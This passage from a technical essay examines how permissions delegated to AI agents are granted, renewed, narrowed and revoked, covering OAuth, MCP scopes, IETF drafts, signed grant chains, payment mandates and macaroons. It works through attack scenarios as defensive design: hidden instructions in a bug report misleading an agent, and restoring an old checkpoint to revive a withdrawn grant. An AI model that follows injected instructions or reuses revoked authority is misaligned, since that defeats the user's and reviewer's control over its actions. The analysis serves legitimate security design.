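It's less clear whether the defences described above would have stopped the thefts. Rotation might have raised an alarm if the attacker had refreshed tokens that Drift later tried to use, but it wouldn't have affected stolen access tokens. The published findings don't show which kind of token the attacker used to export the data, or whether the tokens rotated. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped if the private keys had been out of the attacker's reach, but the attacker was inside Drift's cloud environment and might have taken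 keys stored next to the tokens.

Checking network addresses was a simpler option, because Drift's real traffic came from a known set of addresses, while much of the attacker's came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Salesloft asked its partners to treat any connection that used a Drift token from an unlisted address as suspect. It now recommends that customers restrict access to known addresses, which crudely ties a token to its sender.

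The first notice to customers, on 20 August, asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce by logging in and authorising it again. It didn't mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). An administrator who followed the instructions completed a full new grant without being told the fact that mattered most to their decision. A renewal can repeat every technical check of the first grant and still give the user too little information to decide whether to refuse.

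### Wider permission and fresher proof

If an agent's token doesn't cover the requested action, the service returns status code 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the action needs. If the token covers the action but the user's login was too weak or too long ago, the service can return the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, defined in a separate standard, RFC 9470. It can also specify an acceptable kind of login or a maximum time since the last one. The client is then supposed to send the user back to the authorisation server.

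Both are step-ups, and a harness that responds to every refusal with a silent refresh will mishandle them:

| Demand | Situation | Result of a silent refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | The user never approved the scope | The authorisation server refuses |
| Wider scope | The user approved the scope earlier, but the current access token omits it | The server can issue it without asking her again |
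| Fresher login | The server keeps the original login time in the new token | The service refuses again |
| Fresher login | The server records the refresh as a new login | The service accepts, although nobody logged in |

The first and third cases only waste time, while the fourth defeats the check. OAuth's rules allow the second, but it can still break the team's policy. If the developer had approved the push scope with a click on Monday morning, the harness could have obtained that scope with a refresh at 15:00 and pushed without her passkey. To prevent this, either the authorisation server must apply the passkey rule when it refreshes a token, or the repository's host must require a recent passkey login as well as the right scope.

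Sending the developer back through the browser doesn't guarantee fresh proof either. If her earlier login is still active, the authorisation server may require only another click. The harness has to pass on the service's conditions so that the server requires the passkey.

### Why MCP clients ask for old and new scopes together

In MCP, a server that lacks the right scope for an operation returns the 403 error with the scopes for that operation. It doesn't have to include any that the client already has. The client then combines the scopes it has previously requested with the new ones, and asks for all of them in a new authorisation. If $S_0$ is the first set of scopes and $C_i$ is the set in the $i$th demand, then after $n$ demands the client asks for

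$$S_n = S_0 \cup C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n$$

Requesting the union of the old and new scopes keeps the agent from losing one permission when it gains another. Suppose the release agent has a token for editing code and needs one for pushing. If the harness requested only the push scope and replaced the old token with the new one, the agent's next edit would fail. The harness would then request the edit scope and lose the push scope, so the developer would have to approve the same two permissions over and over.

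The drawback is that the set can only grow. If the agent needs permission to change a database setting once on Monday, that permission appears in every later request, and on Wednesday a hidden instruction could still lead the agent to use it. The approval page also gets longer, so the developer may overlook the one new item in a list she has seen several times.

Under this rule, the union contains every scope the client has *requested*, not only those the user has granted. If the developer refused a scope on Monday, Tuesday's request would include it again. It would also include a scope that she approved and the reviewer later withdrew, unless the harness removed it from its own record. The authorisation server can refuse these scopes, and so can the developer if the server's approval page lets her choose them separately. Otherwise she has to accept the old scopes to get the new one.

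MCP's step-up procedure has no step for dropping scopes or revoking earlier tokens. But it lets a client respond to the error in another appropriate way, so a harness could keep separate tokens for editing and pushing, or discard its tokens at the end of a phase and start again with a shorter list of scopes. Either way, the developer would have to approve more requests. Requesting a narrower access token at the next refresh is easier, but on a server that follows RFC 6749 the refresh token would still cover the full union of scopes.

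MCP is also designed to keep the first request small. The client should request the scopes listed in the server's initial refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list of supported scopes. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, so if a server lists every scope it has, the agent will start with far too much access.

### Tying tokens to the right server

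An agent may use a dozen tools and several authorisation servers, so it could send a credential to the wrong server. MCP clients must name the intended tool server whenever they request a token, including when they refresh one. The tool server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Clients must send a tool server only tokens from the authorisation server it uses.

The first grant is also exposed to mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. MCP clients therefore record the expected server's identity before they open the browser and compare it with the identity in the reply. If the two identities differ, the client must stop without sending the code anywhere.

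Older authorisation servers don't include their identity in the reply, so the rule has an exception:

| The server has announced that it includes its identity | The reply includes it | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the record |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the record |
| No | No | Continues |

The rule in the second row prevents a downgrade, since an attacker can't avoid the check by removing the identity from the reply. The rule in the last row leaves older servers unprotected. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to make the identity compulsory for servers.

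These rules cover only remote tools reached over HTTP, and even there MCP makes authorisation optional. A local tool that communicates through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead. If the release agent pushes through such a tool with a long-lived key, MCP's rules on scopes and step-ups don't apply.

### Refresh tokens in MCP clients

An agent without a refresh token has to stop when its access token expires and wait for the user to log in again. In February, *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (Dawson, 2026) reported that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't explicitly asking for refresh tokens. Some authorisation servers issue one only if the client requests a scope called `offline_access`, and clients lacked information about which servers expected it. Users of those servers had to log in frequently.

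MCP adopted Dawson's proposal. A client that wants refresh tokens should now declare that it supports them, and it may add `offline_access` if the authorisation server lists that scope. It can't assume it will receive a refresh token, because the authorisation server still decides whether to issue one. Tool servers shouldn't ask for `offline_access` themselves, since an action never requires long-lived access. Dawson rejected a rule that servers should always issue refresh tokens, partly because some clients can't store them securely. He also warned that clients describe their own abilities, so a malicious one could claim support to get a long-lived token.

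Without a refresh token, the release team's agent would stop on Monday night until the developer logged in again. That would be a nuisance, though it would give her a chance to notice that the reviewer had changed the permissions. But access tokens often last about an hour, and someone who has to log in every hour is unlikely to reconsider the task each time.

### Proposals at the IETF

Parecki's draft, dated 24 July 2026, would make it easier for clients to widen their access without a new authorisation. The user would approve a broad set of scopes at the start. The server would issue an access token for only what the client needs immediately, and a refresh token for everything the user approved. A new field, `refresh_token_scope`, would list the refresh token's scopes, and the client should use a refresh to get any of them.

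In Parecki's example, a user approves access to her profile and to payments, but the first access token covers only the profile. When the client needs to make a payment, it exchanges the refresh token for an access token that covers payments and lasts five minutes. Someone who steals an access token therefore gains little, because the tokens that cover payments expire so quickly.

Under MCP's approach, the developer decides when the agent needs to push, and she can see why it wants to. Under Parecki's, she decides before anyone knows whether the agent will need to push, and the later refresh happens without prompting her. A misled agent could then trigger the wider access without her knowledge. The draft does let the authorisation server refuse a refresh, impose extra conditions or narrow the refresh token at any time, and it strongly recommends tying the refresh token to a key. The team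 could use those conditions to require a passkey before a push, but the draft doesn't require servers to impose any.

Parecki's proposal is an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and it expires in January 2027 unless he updates it. Rosomakho and Weith's proposal for separate refresh keys also began as an individual draft. OAuth 2.1, which MCP bases its rules on, was still a draft in March 2026. That month, the OAuth working group published a new version of *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), which extends RFC 9700 to threats that researchers have discovered since that RFC was published.

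## How can a grant be tied to the context in which it was given?

To tie a grant to its context, the issuer writes facts about that context into the grant and signs it. The program that enforces the grant compares those facts with the current situation, and refuses or asks again if they differ. OAuth tokens usually contain few such facts. A token tied only to the harness's key and the repository's host would still let the release agent edit migrations after the reviewer forbade it.

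### What each binding stops

A grant can contain at least eight bindings, and each stops a different attack.

| Binding | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|
| The user | An agent that serves several people uses one person's approval for another |
| The agent's key | A thief uses a grant copied from a log or a backup |
| The task | An attacker reuses an approval from an earlier task |
| The resource and arguments | A misled agent pushes to the live branch when the developer approved only staging |
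| The content of files and tool descriptions | Someone changes a script or a tool but keeps its approved name |
| The policy epoch | Someone presents a genuine grant from before a change in permissions |
| The assurance used | A click renews a permission that requires a passkey |
| The preceding grant | Someone hides or reorders earlier grants, or renews from one that no longer applies |

A grant should name the user and the agent separately. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, whose assistant uses an administrator's account to get her access to a dashboard. The log shows only a service account, so nobody can later find out who wanted the access or who approved it. OAuth has a field for the program that acts on a user's behalf, but McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there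 is no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

Methods for tying tokens to keys are also still being developed. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group spent a meeting in September on a proposal to do this with signed HTTP messages, as an alternative to DPoP.

Content bindings can cover an agent's results as well as its files. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) ties authority to the exact attempt that produced a result and to the version of the material involved. Such a rule would have caught the Hermes attack, which reused the security check from a clean version for malicious files.

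### A signed chain of grants

The construction below is illustrative and doesn't describe any product or standard. A small grant service, separate from the harness, signs every grant for the release. The harness doesn't have the signing key, because it could then write grants for itself. Grant number $n$ is

$$g_n = (n,\ u,\ k,\ t,\ P_n,\ c_n,\ e_n,\ x_n,\ h_{n-1}), \qquad h_n = \text{Hash}(g_n)$$

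- $n$ is the sequence number, $u$ the user, $k$ a hash of the agent's public key, and $t$ the task.
- $P_n$ lists the permissions, with the resource that each one covers and the assurance behind it.
- $c_n$ is the context digest, a hash of whatever facts the team has decided must not change. Here it covers the test program and the descriptions of the agent's tools.
- $e_n$ is the epoch and $x_n$ the expiry time.
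- $h_{n-1}$ is the hash of the previous grant. Grant 1 has no predecessor, so $h_0$ is a fixed starting value.

| | Grant 1 | Grant 2 | Grant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Whole repository (click) | Whole repository (click) | Everything except migrations (click) |
| Run tests | Yes (click) | Yes (click) | Yes (click) |
| Push to staging | No | Yes (passkey) | Yes (passkey) |
| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 |
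| Expiry | Thursday 18:00 | Thursday 18:00 | Thursday 18:00 |
| Previous hash | $h_0$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |

The epoch matches the sequence number here because every grant changes the permissions. If the service issued grant 4 only to extend the expiry, the epoch would stay at 3. An administrator could also raise the epoch without issuing a grant, which would suspend the agent until somebody renewed its permissions.

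The service stores the latest grant's hash and the current epoch as the head of the chain. It signs a new grant only if the grant's previous hash matches the head, and it updates the head in the same indivisible step, so two simultaneous renewals can't both replace the same grant. Suppose the developer asks to extend grant 2 just as the reviewer narrows it to remove permission to edit migrations. If the service handles the reviewer's change first, the developer's request no longer matches the head, and she has to make a new one based on grant 3. Without this rule, her extension could restore the permission, even though she meant only to give the agent more time.

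### The verifier's checks

A verifier sits between the agent and the repository, and handles every edit, test run and push. For each action, it performs these checks in order:

1. Verify the grant service's signature.
2. Make the harness prove that it holds the agent's private key, and confirm that the user and task match the request.
3. Confirm that the grant hasn't expired.
4. Confirm that the grant permits the action on that resource, with the assurance that policy requires.
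5. Recompute the context digest and compare it with the one in the grant.
6. Obtain the current head from the grant service, and confirm that the grant's hash and epoch match it.

The verifier checks the head last because the head could change during the other checks. A short gap remains between this last check and the action. Closing it would require the verifier to perform both as one indivisible step.

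| Time | Grant and action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:00 | Grant 1, run the tests | Accepted |
| Monday 14:00 | Grant 1, push to staging | Refused, because grant 1 doesn't permit pushing |
| Monday 17:00 | Grant 2, push to staging | Accepted |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Grant 3, edit ordinary code | Accepted |
| Wednesday 09:05 | Grant 3, edit a migration | Refused, because grant 3 excludes migrations |
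| Wednesday 09:05 | Grant 2, edit a migration | Refused, because grant 2 isn't the head |

On Wednesday, grant 2 passes the first five checks and fails only the comparison with the head. Its signature is genuine, the harness still has the right key, the grant is valid until Thursday, it permits edits to migrations, and the test program and tools haven't changed.

### Why a chain can't show which grant is the latest

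With a hash chain, anyone who has all three grants and the service's public key can confirm that grant 3 follows grant 2 and that nobody has altered or removed a grant in between. But the chain doesn't prove that its last grant is the latest one issued. Grants 1 and 2 were the complete chain on Monday night, and they still form a valid chain after the reviewer's decision on Tuesday. An attacker can therefore pass off grant 2 as current just by leaving out grant 3.

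The verifier therefore needs to get the current head from a source the agent can't roll back. If the verifier reads the head from the session's files, restoring Monday's checkpoint also restores $h_2$ and epoch 2, and grant 2 passes all six checks.

An attacker could also record the service's signed answer on Monday and replay it on Wednesday. To prevent this, the verifier can send a new random number with each query and require the service to include it in the signed answer. If a query for every action is too slow, the service can sign a statement of the head that stays valid for, say, five minutes. A verifier may then accept a grant for up to five minutes after it has been replaced. When the verifier can't reach the service and has no valid statement, it has to refuse. Otherwise an attacker could get grant 2 accepted by cutting the connection.

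A verifier can also store the highest epoch it has received. That would help a verifier that processed grant 3 on Tuesday, but not a replacement machine that starts on Wednesday without that record.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two designs, IBCTs and AIP, in which each program that handles a request adds a signed entry to a chain. The chain both proves permission and records what happened, which helps investigators. But every program has to sign, and this can't always be enforced when a system combines products from different makers. Even a complete chain can't show whether anyone has since withdrawn the permission.

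### Rich authorisation requests

Existing standards and designs provide some of these bindings. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets a program send a structured description of the access it wants in place of a list of scopes. Its main example is a payment of 123.50 euros, with the payee's name and account number and the address of the payment server. The authorisation server uses these details to ask for the user's consent, then attaches what she approved to the token. The release agent could similarly request permission to push to one branch of one repository.

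A description covers every combination of the values it lists. If a program requests read and write access to contacts and photos in one description, it gets all four combinations. To read contacts and write photos but nothing else, it has to send two descriptions.

The authorisation server must reject any description that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. This prevents a silent downgrade, in which a program asks for a limit and the server issues a token without it.

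The standard is less helpful for renewal. A server that receives a new request has to work out whether it asks for more permissions than the old one. This depends on the service, since permission to write includes permission to read in some services but not in others, so Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard way to compare two requests. As with scopes, issuing a token with fewer permissions doesn't change the user's original approval. If the program doesn't specify details when it asks for a token, the server decides which to include.

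The initial request also passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter or replace it. If that risk matters, the program has to sign the request or send it directly to the authorisation server.

### Transaction tokens

A request to a large company's systems may pass through many internal services. If each one receives the agent's access token, any compromised service can steal it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an OAuth working group draft dated July 2026, proposes that the service that first receives the request exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which the internal services then pass along unchanged.

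| Field | What it binds |
|---|---|
| `txn` | One transaction, by a unique number |
| `sub` | The user or program for whom the transaction runs |
| `aud` | The group of systems that may accept the token |
| `scope` | The purpose of the transaction |
| `tctx` | Details that must stay the same, such as an order for 100 shares |
| `rctx` | Circumstances, such as the network address and how the user logged in |
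| `req_wl` | The program that requested the token |
| `exp` | The expiry time |

The fields for details and circumstances are recommended but not compulsory, so a valid transaction token may lack the share order altogether.

The draft states that a transaction token "is not resistant to replay attacks". The token's main protection is that it expires within minutes. A service can also store each transaction number and refuse repeats. This works well on one machine, but several copies of a service running at once need a shared record. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible.

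A replacement token can permit less than the original but never more. It must keep the same transaction number, user and group of systems, and an expired token can't be replaced. If the token service can't determine what the original credential permitted, it must refuse the request rather than treat the credential as unlimited. A replacement may last longer than the original, so the draft recommends limiting the number of replacements. The token service may check whether the access token behind the request has been revoked, but it doesn't have to. If it skips that check, it can keep issuing transaction tokens from a revoked access token until the access token expires.

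*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from October, adds a record of the agents involved. The token would name the agent that started the transaction and the latest one to handle it, optionally with their session identifiers, and count the hand-offs between them. It could also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. That level rates the agents, so it can't replace a record of how the user confirmed the grant.

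An agent has to request a replacement token before it calls another service, or the record falls out of date. Compatibility is also a problem, because services following the main draft ignore fields they don't understand. An older service would therefore accept one of Raut's tokens but disregard its agent history, including any limit that a newer service would enforce. Rich authorisation requests, by contrast, require a server to reject fields it doesn't understand.

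### Signed payment mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies similar ideas to shopping agents. Its basic unit is the mandate, a signed statement of what the user has authorised. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout.
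3. The user reviews and signs the mandates on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model.
4. The merchant compares the hash in the mandate with the checkout it signed.

A misled agent can't transfer the approval to a different basket, because the hash would change. UCP (2026), a commerce protocol designed to work with AP2, puts the whole checkout and the merchant's signature inside the checkout mandate. The signature on the mandate then also covers the merchant's signature, much as a TLS server signs the client's offer together with its own choice.

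If the user won't be present, she signs an open mandate in advance. It contains the agent's public key, limits on the purchase and, ideally, an expiry time just long enough for the task. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular checkout, and the merchant confirms that the checkout meets the limits.

An open mandate could fit several purchases, so a dishonest agent might use it more than once. AP2 forbids reuse unless the agent has received a rejection of its previous attempt. But the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker won't follow the rule. A merchant knows only about its own sales, so it can't detect that the agent has used the mandate at another shop. The company that supplies the payment details is in a better position to prevent reuse, provided it keeps a record of used approvals outside the agent, as CapLease does.

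### PAuth and the origin of arguments

All these designs need somebody to state the values, or limits on them, before the agent acts. This is awkward for a request such as "pay a quarter of my balance", because the user may not know the amount. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed PAuth for such cases. The earlier tests used only its rule that ties permissions to the task, but the full system also tracks where each argument came from.

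Suppose a user asks an agent to check her Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase account.

1. She signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the parts that determine the transfer, which are the condition, the recipient and the formula for the amount. The researchers call the result a slice.
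3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope that also records which request produced the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and accepts the transfer.

If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. The agent can't invent a different balance because it can't produce Citi's signature.

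Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an argument, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user, and all 100 did after the researchers rewrote the vague ones to include every detail. One vague task asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack.

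The translation step cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and every server involved has to do its own translation. Each server also has to read the user's whole task, which may reveal things it wouldn't otherwise learn.

PAuth doesn't prevent replay. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could repeat an authorised call from another session, and they leave it to each server to keep sessions apart. Their test calls don't include exact repeats of a permitted one. A bank that used PAuth would still need a record of used approvals to stop a second $300 payment. It would also need something like an epoch if someone other than the user could withdraw permission partway through the task.

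### How much of the context to bind

The hardest objection to context binding came up in the comparison with TLS: covering too little permits replay, while covering everything voids the grant at each harmless edit. Digests that cover many items fail quickly. Suppose a digest covers $m$ items, and each has an independent probability $p$ of changing in any given hour. The chance that the grant survives the hour is

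$$(1-p)^m$$

If each item independently has a probability $p = 0.01$ of changing, a digest of five items stays the same 95% of the time, but a digest of 200 items stays the same only 13% of the time.

There is no general method yet for choosing the minimum. Rich authorisation requests leave the choice of fields to each service, and the transaction-token draft calls only for a purpose as narrow as the deployment allows. PAuth comes closest, because a slice keeps only what affects a particular call. If the same task also involves an email, changes to the email don't affect the permission to pay. But a slice covers values that pass between tools, not the contents of a script that a tool will run, so it wouldn't detect the altered scripts from the live tests on coding agents.

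For the release agent, a sensible choice depends on the permission:

| Permission | Bind | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code | The repository and the permitted folders | File contents, because changing them is the agent's job |
| Run tests | The test program, its libraries and the tool description | The code under test |
| Push to staging | The branch and the exact version of the code | The rest of the working folder |

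Each permission should have its own digest, so that an update to the test program suspends testing without stopping the agent's edits. The list of libraries can be long, since one library often loads others, so the team could package the test program with its libraries and settings and bind the permission to a hash of the package. Binding each push to an exact version of the code is stricter than the grants in the release example. The developer would have to use her passkey for every new version, which may be reasonable for a few pushes a day but not for dozens.

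There isn't much evidence about how tightly a grant should be tied to its context. Exact-resource rules removed most of the attacks in the AgentDojo experiment, but it didn't measure how much extra work they caused. PAuth's tests measured both the attacks stopped and the questions asked, but on short tasks. Only 26 of the 100 tasks needed five or more tool calls, and none involved people editing the surrounding files over three days.

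A grant is easiest to tie to its context when the action is small and known in advance. In Biometric Update's example, Emily's confirmation covers the agent, her account, one dashboard and a single request for viewing access. The system accepts the confirmation only once, and a request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. A developer starting a three-day release on Monday morning can't specify the agent's actions this completely.

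### Why a hash of the conversation doesn't establish what the user meant

A hash of the whole conversation in which the user gave her approval would prove that nobody had changed the text since, which is useful in a dispute. However, it would also cover web pages, tool output and any instruction hidden in a bug report, without distinguishing these from the developer's own words.

Even a user's own words can fit more than one action. In one of PAuth's test tasks, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The resulting slice takes the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions. If two people had each sent her 10.00, the slice would permit a refund of whichever payment came first in the list, and her signature on the task would be valid whether or not that was the payment she meant.

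Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task is clear and that the user has reviewed it carefully. They argue that a mistranslation would rarely permit a harmful call, because the wrong rule would have to match the attacker's account number or amount by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors but less convincing when the agent and the server both use language models. The two could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the server would then accept the agent's mistake.

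A short statement on a trusted screen is better evidence of what the user agreed to. Biometric Update recommends that the record state what the user saw and that the approval cover only that. For the release, the screen could show the branch and the code version, and state that the code contains no changes to migrations. The developer would sign exactly that text with her passkey. Her signature wouldn't prove that she had read the text, but a reviewer could later compare the text with what the agent did.

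## Can capabilities keep delegated authority from growing or coming back?

Capabilities can keep delegated authority from growing, because a program can pass on only the access it already has. To stop withdrawn authority from coming back, a system also needs a record of which permissions have ended, stored where an old copy of the record can't replace it.

In the signed chain of grants, a central service had to issue every narrower grant, whereas the holder of a capability can often make one itself. This suits an agent that starts helpers at night when nobody is available, but wider and narrower versions of the same permission can then exist at the same time.

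### Lists of capabilities

Capabilities date from the 1960s, when several people's programs began to share one computer. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposed that each computation have its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. The program refers to a segment by the number of its entry, so it cannot refer to a segment that isn't on its list.

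In this design, a program that "forks" starts a new process that shares its whole list of capabilities. A sub-agent that starts inside its parent's live session similarly shares its parent's permissions. A program could also create a separate computation below itself, with its own list. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the creator could copy a capability to that list with specified access rights, and later delete that capability. Many agent platforms still offer only the equivalent of the fork sixty years later.

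### The compiler and the billing file

The confused deputy got its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy (1988) calls his account of it in *The Confused Deputy* "nearly true". A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

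The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, but couldn't indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have supplied one, and giving the compiler only the file's name wouldn't have let it write there.

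This protection is weaker for an AI agent. The compiler's code determines which capability it uses for each job, while a language model chooses among its capabilities partly based on text that strangers wrote. If a bug report tells the release agent to push to the live branch, the attempt fails because the agent has no reference to that branch, but an instruction to push a harmful change to staging could succeed because the agent already has that reference. Capabilities therefore limit the damage to what the agent can do with those it holds at the time, which is a good reason to take each one back as soon as the agent has finished with it.

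### A forwarder that can be switched off

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) show in *Capability Myths Demolished* that an owner can revoke a capability by making it useless, although many researchers had believed that revocation was impossible. They agree that in systems where capabilities are references between objects, only the holder can give up the reference itself.

For the release, the team would give the agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes each request on to the migrations folder, rather than a direct reference to the folder. The team would keep a separate control that switches the forwarder off. When the reviewer uses this control on Tuesday, the agent still has its reference, but requests no longer reach the folder. If the agent had shared the reference with a helper, the helper would lose access at the same moment, because its requests pass through the same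 forwarder.

The agent must never obtain a direct reference to the folder, for instance in one of the folder's replies. The forwarder must keep its state outside the session, or restoring Monday's checkpoint could switch it back on. The team would also need separate forwarders for migrations and ordinary code, or one that could tell them apart. Otherwise, to stop migrations, the reviewer would have to stop all the agent's edits.

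References also limit how far a permission can spread. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can give a capability only to a program it can already reach. If no path of references connects a helper to anything that holds the push capability, the helper can't acquire it. This works because the operating system or programming language controls how programs pass references. A token for an online service is data that an agent can write to a file or paste into a message, so limiting its use requires cryptography.

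### How a macaroon accumulates restrictions

A macaroon is a token whose holder can restrict it further without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it to replace plain bearer tokens (*Macaroons*, 2014). Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that every request made with the token must meet.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Someone without the key can't compute the code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The service chooses an identifier $id$ for the macaroon and a secret root key $K$, and computes the first signature. Whoever adds a caveat $c_i$ computes a new signature, using the previous one as the key:

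$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order and only the latest signature. Suppose the repository's host issues $M_0$ for editing the repository, and somebody narrows it twice:

| Macaroon | Caveats | Signature | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | None | $\sigma_0$ | Edit the whole repository |
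| $M_1$ | No migrations | $\sigma_1$ | Edit everything except migrations |
| $M_2$ | No migrations; tests folder only | $\sigma_2$ | Edit the tests |

A helper that receives only $M_2$ can add a caveat, such as an expiry time, by using $\sigma_2$ as the next key. To remove the last caveat, it would need $\sigma_1$, the key used to compute $\sigma_2$, and it can't work out $\sigma_1$ from $\sigma_2$. To drop "no migrations" but keep "tests folder only", it would need $\text{HMAC}(\sigma_0, c_2)$, which it can't compute because it doesn't have $\sigma_0$ either. If the helper deletes a caveat from the list but keeps $\sigma_2$, the host recomputes the signatures from $K$ and gets a different signature from the one the helper sent. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally studies the security of such schemes and, according to Birgisson and colleagues,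 includes complete proofs for three constructions.

Every caveat must hold, so an extra one can never widen the permission. If $M_1$ expires on Thursday and the helper adds a Friday expiry, the token still stops working on Thursday. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for OAuth tokens built as macaroons, where the earliest expiry applies. So the holder can't renew a macaroon by adding caveats and has to go back to an issuer.

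The host must also refuse any request with a caveat it doesn't recognise, since it can't confirm that the condition holds. This avoids the silent downgrade that occurs when an older service ignores an unfamiliar field in a transaction token.

Authority can still grow without any change to the token if the service changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Older macaroons may contain no caveat about operations, because the service only allowed reading when it issued them. The service therefore has to refuse deletion under old macaroons, or include a version number in each macaroon from the start.

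Macaroons take little computation. On the researchers' server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA signature, so it is practical for a service to issue macaroons that last only seconds. However, only the issuing service can verify them, because verification requires the root key, and anyone else with that key could forge new ones. As of 2024 there was also no standard for macaroons, which Madden lists among the reasons not to use them.

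### Why an earlier macaroon still works

Suppose the agent receives $M_0$ on Monday. On Tuesday, the harness implements the reviewer's decision by adding a "no migrations" caveat to produce $M_1$, which it uses from then on. On Wednesday, the harness restores Monday's checkpoint and presents the $M_0$ stored in it. The host computes $\text{HMAC}(K, id)$, gets $\sigma_0$ and accepts the token. The harness did not have to remove a caveat, because $M_0$ never had one.

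Macaroons work well for delegation because the giver withholds the wider token. In Birgisson and colleagues' main example, an online forum gives a user a restricted macaroon for a storage service and keeps its own macaroon. But when a reviewer narrows an agent's existing permission, the agent has already held the wider token, and copies may be in checkpoints, backups and logs.

The signatures show the host that $M_1$ came from $M_0$, but not when anyone added the caveat or whether $M_0$ should still work. If someone added the same caveat to $M_0$ again on Wednesday, the result would be identical to Tuesday's $M_1$. Two helpers could also hold different macaroons derived from $M_0$, neither of which replaces the other.

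### How to make an earlier macaroon stop working

Birgisson and colleagues describe several ways to revoke macaroons. Applied to the release, they would work like this:

| Method | Why the host refuses $M_0$ on Wednesday | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry caveat | $M_0$ expired on Monday night | Frequent renewal |
| Epoch caveat | $M_0$ requires epoch 2, and the current epoch is 3 | An up-to-date counter at the host |
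| Deleting the root key | The host no longer has the key that belongs to $id$ | A database of keys |
| Third-party caveat | The agent can't get fresh confirmation for $M_0$ | A service that is online and knows the current policy |

The issuer has to include the expiry, epoch or third-party caveat in $M_0$ before the agent receives it. A caveat that the harness adds on Tuesday restricts only the new copy. Deleting the root key also works on macaroons already in use, but it cancels $M_1$ and every other macaroon derived from $M_0$, so the host has to issue a replacement for the work that is allowed to continue.

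A third-party caveat requires proof from another service that some condition holds. Here the condition would be that a particular grant is still in force, and the proof would come from the team's grant service:

1. The host creates a new secret key $r$ for the caveat. It puts two encrypted copies of $r$ in the macaroon, one that the grant service can read, together with the condition, and one that the host can read later.
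2. Before an edit, the harness sends the grant service its part of the caveat.
3. The grant service decrypts it and checks the condition. If the grant is in force, it uses $r$ to create a second macaroon, called a discharge, with its own expiry time, say five minutes ahead.
4. The harness binds the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the host. The binding prevents another service that receives the discharge from using it with a different macaroon.
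5. The host recovers $r$ from its own copy, verifies the discharge and checks its expiry.

After the reviewer's decision, the grant service stops issuing discharges for the old grant. Restoring Monday's checkpoint brings back $M_0$ and perhaps an old discharge, but that discharge has expired. A discharge issued just before the decision could still work for up to five minutes.

The protection depends on what the grant service checks. If it confirms only that the user still has an account, it will keep discharging the caveat on a permission that the reviewer has withdrawn. The caveat has to identify the grant, and the service has to compare that grant with the latest one. The cryptography makes the agent ask again, but the service still needs an ordinary record of current permissions to answer.

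### Giving part of a grant to a sub-agent

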